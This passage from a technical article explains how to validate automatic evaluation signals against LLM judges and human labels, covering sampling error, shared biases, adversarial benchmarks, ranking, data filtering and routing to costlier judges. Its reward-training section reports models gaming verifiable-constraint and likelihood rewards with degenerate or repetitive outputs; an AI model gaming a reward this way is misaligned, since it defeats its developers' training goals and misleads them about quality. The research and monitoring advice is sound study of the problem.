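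Agreement can easily fall by chance when the sample is small. If the true agreement rate is 80% and only 20 pairs remain, the measured rate will be 70% or less about one time in five. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will show a misleading dip.

### Which causes researchers have observed

Published plots of an automatic signal's agreement with a pairwise judge against a perturbation threshold are hard to find. In the MT-Bench and *DecipherPref* results, GPT-4's agreement with people rises as the quality gap grows. The closest result to a fall is the drop from 83% to 58% for Mistral's responses, but there the evaluators changed the perturbation instead of filtering the pairs.

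| Cause | Trace in the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of pairs changes | Agreement is steady within each type of perturbation | Arithmetic, though Le and colleagues show that common scales can rank paraphrases as large changes |
| Both responses fail | Ties, order reversals and flips increase | Observed instability on similar responses, arithmetic for the fall in agreement |
| The signal measures surface change | The judge's verdicts are stable, but the signal confidently disagrees | Observed when Zheng and colleagues padded lists |
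| The judge sees the wrong instruction | Agreement drops below 50% on strongly changed instructions | Arithmetic |
| The judge sees a corrupted instruction | The judge also makes more errors on pairs with known answers | Observed on single texts |
| Refusals or short answers | The length gap jumps, and disagreements cluster on short responses | Observed in the responses, arithmetic for the fall in agreement |
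| Large margins select errors | The signal's largest margins conflict with a second signal | Observed for pairs chosen because the signals conflict |
| Few pairs remain | The fall is no larger than in random samples of the same size | Follows from sampling error |

### Finding the cause

The evaluator should start by comparing agreement on mild and strong perturbations for the same instructions. This is easiest if each instruction has a mild, a moderate and a strong version of the same type of perturbation. If agreement holds steady in this comparison but falls when the threshold filters the full dataset, the mix of pairs is the likely cause. If each instruction has only one pair, building extra versions for about 100 instructions would give a rough answer.

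Next, the evaluator should equalize the sample sizes. In the selection example, this means drawing 120 of the 400 pairs at random, computing the agreement rate, and repeating this perhaps 10,000 times. The rates would average 80%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Only about one draw in 1,000 would give 70% or less, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. If several pairs share an instruction, the evaluator should instead draw instructions at random and include all the pairs for each.

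Pairs above a high threshold are also above every lower one, so neighbouring points on the curve are not independent. To test for a trend, the evaluator should use non-overlapping bands, such as edit shares of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. A slope test like Khomiakov and Frellsen's can then check for an overall decline, but it can miss a curve that rises and then falls, so the evaluator should also look at the plot.

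That plot should show ties, order reversals and the typical difference in length alongside agreement. If ties and reversals rise as agreement falls, the paired responses are probably harder for the judge to tell apart. A sudden jump in the length difference suggests refusals or cut-off responses. If none of these measures changes, the cause is more likely to be the signal or the mix of pairs. The evaluator should include the pairs left out of the main agreement rate, because the change may appear there first.

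The evaluator should then break the results down by perturbation type and recalculate the overall agreement rate with a fixed mix of types, as in the selection example. A modest change within a type that has few pairs may be due to chance. For example, an agreement rate of 50% on 60 style-only pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points.

Finally, someone should read a sample by hand, such as 30 disagreements from pairs above the high threshold and 30 from the pairs it removed. Without knowing which response the signal or the judge picked, the reader should check which instruction the judge received, whether either response follows it, and what the perturbation changed. A problem that never appears in 30 sampled pairs could still affect up to about 10% of the group they came from, so this step is better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. If the judge received the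 wrong instruction, the evaluator should fix the code and rerun every threshold, since the same bug may have affected the low-threshold results too.

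## What agreement with the judge does and does not show

A high agreement rate shows that the signal usually makes the same choice as the judge. It doesn't show how often the signal agrees with people, because the signal and the judge may make the same mistakes. It is also weak evidence of how the signal will perform in a particular use, such as ranking or training models.

### From the judge's verdicts to people's

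Suppose again that the signal matches the judge on 80% of pairs and the judge matches people on 85% of the same pairs, with no ties. The signal then matches people on between 65% and 95% of pairs, depending on how often it matches them when the judge does not.

Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the signal and the judge agree, *h* the share on which the judge and people agree, and *k* the share on which the signal and people both disagree with the judge. All three agree on *a* + *h* − 1 + *k* of the pairs. Adding the pairs on which the signal and people agree against the judge gives

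agreement between signal and people = *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*k*

With the figures above, this is 65% + 2*k*, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 15%. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, *k* is 3%, which gives the earlier figure of 71%.

A less reliable judge widens the range. If the judge matches people on only 70% of pairs, roughly what Wedgwood and colleagues found for general conversation, the signal could agree with people on anywhere from 50% to 90% of them.

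When the signal and the judge make the same errors, the signal's agreement with people moves towards the bottom of the range. Suppose the signal matches people's preference and the judge does not on only three pairs in every 100, and on all three the judge picked a long response while people preferred a short one. If a developer gives length more weight and the signal's choice changes on only those pairs, its agreement with the judge rises from 80% to 83%, but its agreement with people falls from 71% to 68%. The same can happen with polish, such as neat headings or a confident tone.

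Another possible shared error is a judge's preference for its own writing, which could favour a signal that uses reference answers from the same model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that this effect is smaller than earlier studies implied. For questions that a judge had answered badly, they compared how often it chose its own answer with how often it chose another model's equally bad answer. On average, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods.

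### Labelling a small sample by hand

A small set of human labels can narrow the range considerably. In the 400-pair example, the signal agreed with the judge on 224 of the 280 decided pairs and disagreed on 56. Let *u* be the share of agreed pairs on which people make the same choice, and *v* the share of disputed pairs on which people side with the signal. Then

agreement between signal and people = 0.8*u* + 0.2*v*

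agreement between judge and people = 0.8*u* + 0.2(1 − *v*)

The difference between these two rates depends only on *v*, so the evaluator needs human labels only for the 56 disputed pairs to find out whether the signal or the judge agrees with people more often. If people agree with the signal on eight of those pairs, the judge's rate of agreement with people is higher by (48 − 8)/280, or about 14 percentage points.

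Estimating the signal's agreement with people also requires *u*. If the evaluator knows that the judge matches people on 85% of these pairs, labelling disputed pairs is enough, because the two equations combine to give 65% + 0.4*v*. If *v* is eight out of 56, the signal's agreement with people is about 71%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the 85% comes from a different dataset, the evaluator also needs to label some agreed pairs. Labelling 80 randomly chosen agreed pairs and 20 randomly chosen disputed pairs would give a margin of about 7 points.

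*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used disputed items to compare GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. The two judges disagreed on 69 of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Members of the research team who could not see which judge had picked which response sided with GPT-6 on 57 of these pairs and with JEV on one, and had no clear preference on the other 11. These labels are strong evidence that GPT-6 is the better judge of such questions.

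To find mistakes that the signal and the judge share, the evaluator needs human labels on pairs where both made the same choice, or pairs designed to mislead both. Pairs on which they disagree can't reveal these mistakes.

### When the worse response looks better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the 419-pair benchmark that *REIFE* used to compare judges. To make its 100 natural pairs, the researchers took examples from existing datasets and edited or discarded those without a clearly better response.

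The other 319 pairs are adversarial. In 226 of them, the worse response answers a similar but different instruction and often comes from a stronger model, so it can be better written than the correct one. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges usually got right, then checked the rest by hand. Two experts who had not built the pairs agreed on 75 of 80 sampled pairs (94%), so the labels depend much less on taste than those in MT-Bench.

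| Evaluator | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on language models' preferences | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| SteamSHP, a small preference model | 63.5% | 31.1% |

The best prompt gave GPT-4 general rules, such as putting instruction following first, and had it write its own criteria and reference answer before comparing the responses.

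All three cheap models did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. These pairs were selected to fool an automatic judge, so the result doesn't show that the models are worse than chance in ordinary use. It does show how shared errors can make a validation misleading. In a later test, GPT-3.5 got only 36% of these pairs right. It could agree with the first reward model on nearly every pair while both were wrong on more than 60% of them.

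Newer judges do better. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 on 355 LLMBar pairs of both kinds, and it picked the correct response 89.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% for JEV. GPT-4 scored about 76% with the plain prompt and 87% with the best one when Zeng and colleagues' results are weighted by the number of pairs of each type.

Li and colleagues also tested how much writing style matters, using 500 questions from another benchmark, RM-Bench. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three versions, one concise, one detailed, and one detailed with markdown. The table includes Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model.

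| Style of the answers | GPT-6 | JEV | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is more elaborate | 90.3% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Same style | 91.8% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Worse answer is more elaborate | 90.1% | 76.6% | 70.6% |

Style barely affected GPT-6 but changed the reward model's accuracy by 21 points. If GPT-6 were the judge, this weakness would therefore appear as disagreement between the two, but only if the validation included elaborate wrong answers. When the better answer is also the more elaborate one, the reward model looks slightly better than GPT-6.

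### Comparing responses side by side can amplify bias

The way an evaluator asks for a verdict also affects how easily polished writing misleads a judge. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had the same models compare responses in two ways. The model either scored each response separately, with the higher score winning, or saw both responses and picked one.

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial, scored separately | LLMBar adversarial, side by side | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, side by side |
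|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On the adversarial pairs, every judge did better when it scored the responses separately. On MT-Bench the result was the opposite, though ties may explain part of that. Jeong and colleagues used the models' raw scores on MT-Bench, which are often the same for two responses. On LLMBar, they weighted the possible scores by their probabilities, which makes exact ties rare.

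In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts examined from side-by-side comparisons, the judge's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the worse response, but the judge picked it anyway. Having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4's from 77.7% to 80.9%, but GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points.

The effect seems to be shrinking as judges improve. Separate scoring beat side-by-side comparison by 16 points for GPT-3.5 but by only 2 for GPT-4o, and GPT-6 did well on LLMBar even though it compared the responses side by side. In a validation against GPT-4, however, a signal that scores responses separately may sometimes disagree with the judge because polish misled the judge.

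### When people disagree with each other

Uncertainty among people can make an automatic evaluator look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond Correlation* by grouping items by how much people agreed on them. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how well people agreed with each other and how well Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority. Both columns use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

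| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge beats the human score only on items where people disagree, though over all items it seems to do as well as a person. On the items in the second row, where people were unanimous, it contradicts their verdict 11% of the time. People score 1.00 there because Elangovan and colleagues included only unanimous items in that group, so the judge's error rate is more informative than the gap between the two scores.

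They found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, using pairs with at least three human votes. When their results for three pairings of models are combined, GPT-4 matched the majority on 39 of the 59 pairs where people were split (66%). That is close to the 67% to 68% of individual human votes that matched the majority on such pairs. Where people were unanimous, GPT-4 agreed with them on 40 of 51 pairs (78%). These samples are small, but a wrong verdict is hardest to excuse when people are unanimous.

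Random labels can appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other if the data contains enough pairs of responses on which people disagree. When two people disagree about which response is better, their agreement on that pair is zero. A coin flip must match one of them, so on average it agrees with a randomly chosen person half the time.

Errors in human labels can also make newer judges look worse than they are. In a sample of 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether answers fit the supplied evidence, JEV and GPT-6 appeared to misjudge the same 26. Li and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the benchmark's label was wrong for 24. With the labels corrected, GPT-6's accuracy on the sample rose from 86.7% to 98.3%.

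An evaluator with several human labels per pair should report agreement on the unanimous pairs separately. A signal that falls well short of full agreement on those pairs has a problem that disagreement among people can't explain.

### Sensitivity and stability

Two further checks need no verdicts from the judge. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, test whether a metric's scores fall when a response gets worse, which they call sensitivity, and whether they hold when only the wording changes, which they call stability. For *N* responses, let *s*ᵢ be the score of response *i*, *w*ᵢ the score of a deliberately worsened version, and *r*ᵢ the score of a version with the same quality but different wording. All scores are on a normalized scale. Then

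sensitivity = (number of responses with *w*ᵢ < *s*ᵢ) / *N*

stability = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|

In the sky example, the worsened version might say that air scatters red light the most, and the reworded version might say "sunshine" instead of "sunlight". If the original scores 0.70, the worsened version 0.55 and the reworded version 0.66, the signal passes the sensitivity test on this response. If rewording changed scores by 0.04 on average, stability would be 0.96.

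A signal needs to do well on both stability and sensitivity. One that gives every response the same score has perfect stability but a sensitivity of 0. A stability of 0.96 can also be poor if the signal's typical score margin is only 0.05, because rewording would then often change which response wins. For a preference signal, the evaluator should also report how often this happens.

Ryan and colleagues applied these tests to metrics that they built for each task. Their method combines existing metrics with criteria written and scored by a language model, then fits the combination to human ratings. About 80 ratings were enough, since correlation with human judgments levelled off after that. On three datasets, the metrics gave the worsened response a lower score 81.0% to 97.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

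Detecting deliberate damage is easier than ranking ordinary responses, though. On the same three datasets, the metrics built with Qwen3-32B had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32 to 0.37 with human ratings. If there were no ties, they would have ordered about 66% to 68% of pairs the same way people did. Low sensitivity to damage is therefore a good reason to reject a signal, but a signal that passes this test still needs its agreement rate measured on natural pairs.

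### Ranking systems

A modest agreement rate can be enough to rank systems because random errors average out. Suppose the judge prefers system 1 on 60% of pairs, and the signal agrees with the judge 70% of the time whichever system the judge prefers. The signal then picks system 1 on 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54% of pairs. This understates system 1's lead but gets the ranking right. With 2,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points.

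The main danger is an error that favours one system. Suppose the judge prefers system 1 on 60% of pairs, but system 2 writes longer responses and the signal favours longer responses. The signal might then agree with the judge on 80% of the pairs where the judge prefers system 2 but only 60% of the pairs where it prefers system 1. Overall agreement is 68%, almost the same as before. The signal picks system 1 on only 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 44% of pairs, so it ranks the systems in the wrong order, and adding more pairs would only make that ranking look more certain.

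Agreement and win rates diverged in one comparison by Elangovan and colleagues, as they did in Rafailov and colleagues' test of summaries. Across 38 pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the human majority preferred GPT-4's answer in 53%. As judges, GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 74% and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred GPT-4's in 45%, so Claude's win rate was closer to the human one. Yet GPT-4 matched the human majority on 61% of individual pairs and Claude on only 50%. The sample is too small to compare the two judges, but an automatic signal can also come closer than another to the judge's win rates while agreeing with the judge on fewer pairs. An evaluator who plans to rank systems should compare the signal's win rates with the judge's for several pairs of systems, and report agreement separately according to which system the judge prefers.

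### Filtering training pairs

A modestly accurate signal can also help clean up a set of labelled training pairs. Suppose 70% of the labels are right, the signal picks the better response 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which the signal matches the label, 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60% of the pairs will remain, and 87.5% of their labels will be right. Discarding the other 40% may be worthwhile if labelled pairs are plentiful.

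The filter works less well when the labels and the signal share errors. If both favour long responses, the signal might match 60% of the wrong labels instead of 25%. About 74% of the remaining labels would then be right, barely better than before, and the remaining errors would mostly teach the model to write longer responses. The filter could also remove most pairs from a task the signal handles badly, such as mathematics. Before training, the developer should have people label a sample of the kept pairs and compare the mix of tasks before and after filtering.

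### Using the signal as a training reward

Agreement measured before training is much weaker evidence for a signal that will be used as a reward. Training makes the model produce more responses that get high scores, including those the signal scores too highly. Such responses may have been too rare in the validation data to affect the agreement rate much.

Suppose one response in 100 is repetitive nonsense that the signal scores above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so getting all of them wrong lowers the signal's agreement rate by at most 2 points. But if a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be nonsense 15% of the time. With 100 samples, the figure is 63%. Reinforcement learning can make nonsense even more common, because each round makes high-scoring responses more likely in the next.

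*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. It studied training in which a program checks whether a response obeys constraints, such as containing exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed one such check with the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". In the OLMo 3 family, models trained this way gave worse answers than earlier versions. When shown the request without its constraints, the earlier version also assigned these answers a lower probability than its own.

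Likelihood therefore looked like a useful signal of quality. Yoon and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B with a small bonus for responses that the original model considered likely given the request alone:

reward = constraint score + 0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood per token)

The bonus applied only if the response met at least one constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

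| Reward used in training | Constraint score | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and bounded likelihood | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Rewarding likelihood made the responses much more likely, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 71% to 18%. Rewarding constraints alone had already cut quality to 2.16, so the likelihood reward doesn't explain the whole drop. But adding it did not restore quality, and it replaced very short responses with long, repetitive ones.

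The bounded version worked better because it stopped rewarding likelihood beyond a certain point. Before training, Yoon and colleagues generated two responses to each request, one with the constraints and one without them, and used their likelihoods as limits. A response between the limits earned the bonus, and one above the upper limit earned no reward. Quality stayed at 4.01, although the model improved less at meeting constraints.

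Ryan and colleagues provide some evidence for using imperfect rewards. They used their metrics to improve an airline customer-service agent with GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites prompts. On 25 test tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimizer used the true success rate as its reward. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. Rewriting prompts also gives a system fewer ways to exploit a signal than training its weights does, so this result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

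A developer who uses an automatic signal as a reward should keep checking it during training. They can regularly sample new pairs from the current model, send them to the judge and recompute the agreement rate. If agreement falls while the average reward rises, the model is probably exploiting the signal. Sudden changes in response length or repetition are also warning signs, and they are easy to monitor.

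### Sending hard pairs to an expensive judge

A cheap signal can also be used to choose which pairs to send to an expensive judge. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, which costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6 per judgment. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and they average its probability for each response over the two orders. The higher average is JEV's confidence. If this reaches a threshold, they keep JEV's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without being given JEV's verdict.

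Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 in advance. The combination was then right on 93.4% of 1,610 new pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone and 90.9% for JEV alone. GPT-6 judged only 31.5% of the pairs, so the combination cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair.

The savings depended on the task. On RewardBench pairs, JEV passed a quarter of its verdicts to GPT-6, and the combination cost 27% as much as GPT-6 alone. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, JEV passed 65% of its verdicts to GPT-6, and the combination cost 67% as much as GPT-6 alone.

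For this use, a modest agreement rate is acceptable if the signal's errors mostly come with low confidence. Li and colleagues showed this in a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of difficult questions. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of them, while JEV combined with GPT-6 scored 90.2%, the same as GPT-6 alone. The combination passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the cost.

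Choosing the threshold took 100 labelled pairs from each set. For each candidate threshold, let *d* be 1 on a pair where the combination is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 where the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. If *d̄* is the average of *d* over *n* pairs and *s* its standard deviation, Li and colleagues accept the lowest threshold that satisfies

*d̄* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

This makes it unlikely that the combination is more than 2 points less accurate than GPT-6. On one of the new sets, a threshold of 0.9 made the combination exactly 2 points less accurate on the 100 labelled pairs. The left side of the formula was −0.043, so they rejected that threshold and chose 0.95, which lost no accuracy on those pairs.

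When Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold many times and required only *d̄* ≥ −0.02, the chosen threshold lost more than 2 points on the remaining pairs in 40% to 50% of trials, however many labels they used. The stricter rule, which allows for uncertainty, reduced this to about 5% of trials with about 100 labels. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced the rate further, to 0.6%.

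High average accuracy does not guarantee that a signal is good at routing, which means deciding which pairs to send to a stronger judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 94.0% of RewardBench pairs, more often than JEV or GPT-6. But when Li and colleagues used its score margin to decide which pairs to send to GPT-6, the combination was 6.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench than GPT-6 alone.

Routing also fails when the signal is confidently wrong. Among RM-Bench verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. On open-ended responses with no reference text, its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. When GPT-6 makes the same mistake as JEV, as it did on 15 of JEV's 75 JudgeBench errors, passing the pair to GPT-6 costs more without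 correcting the verdict.
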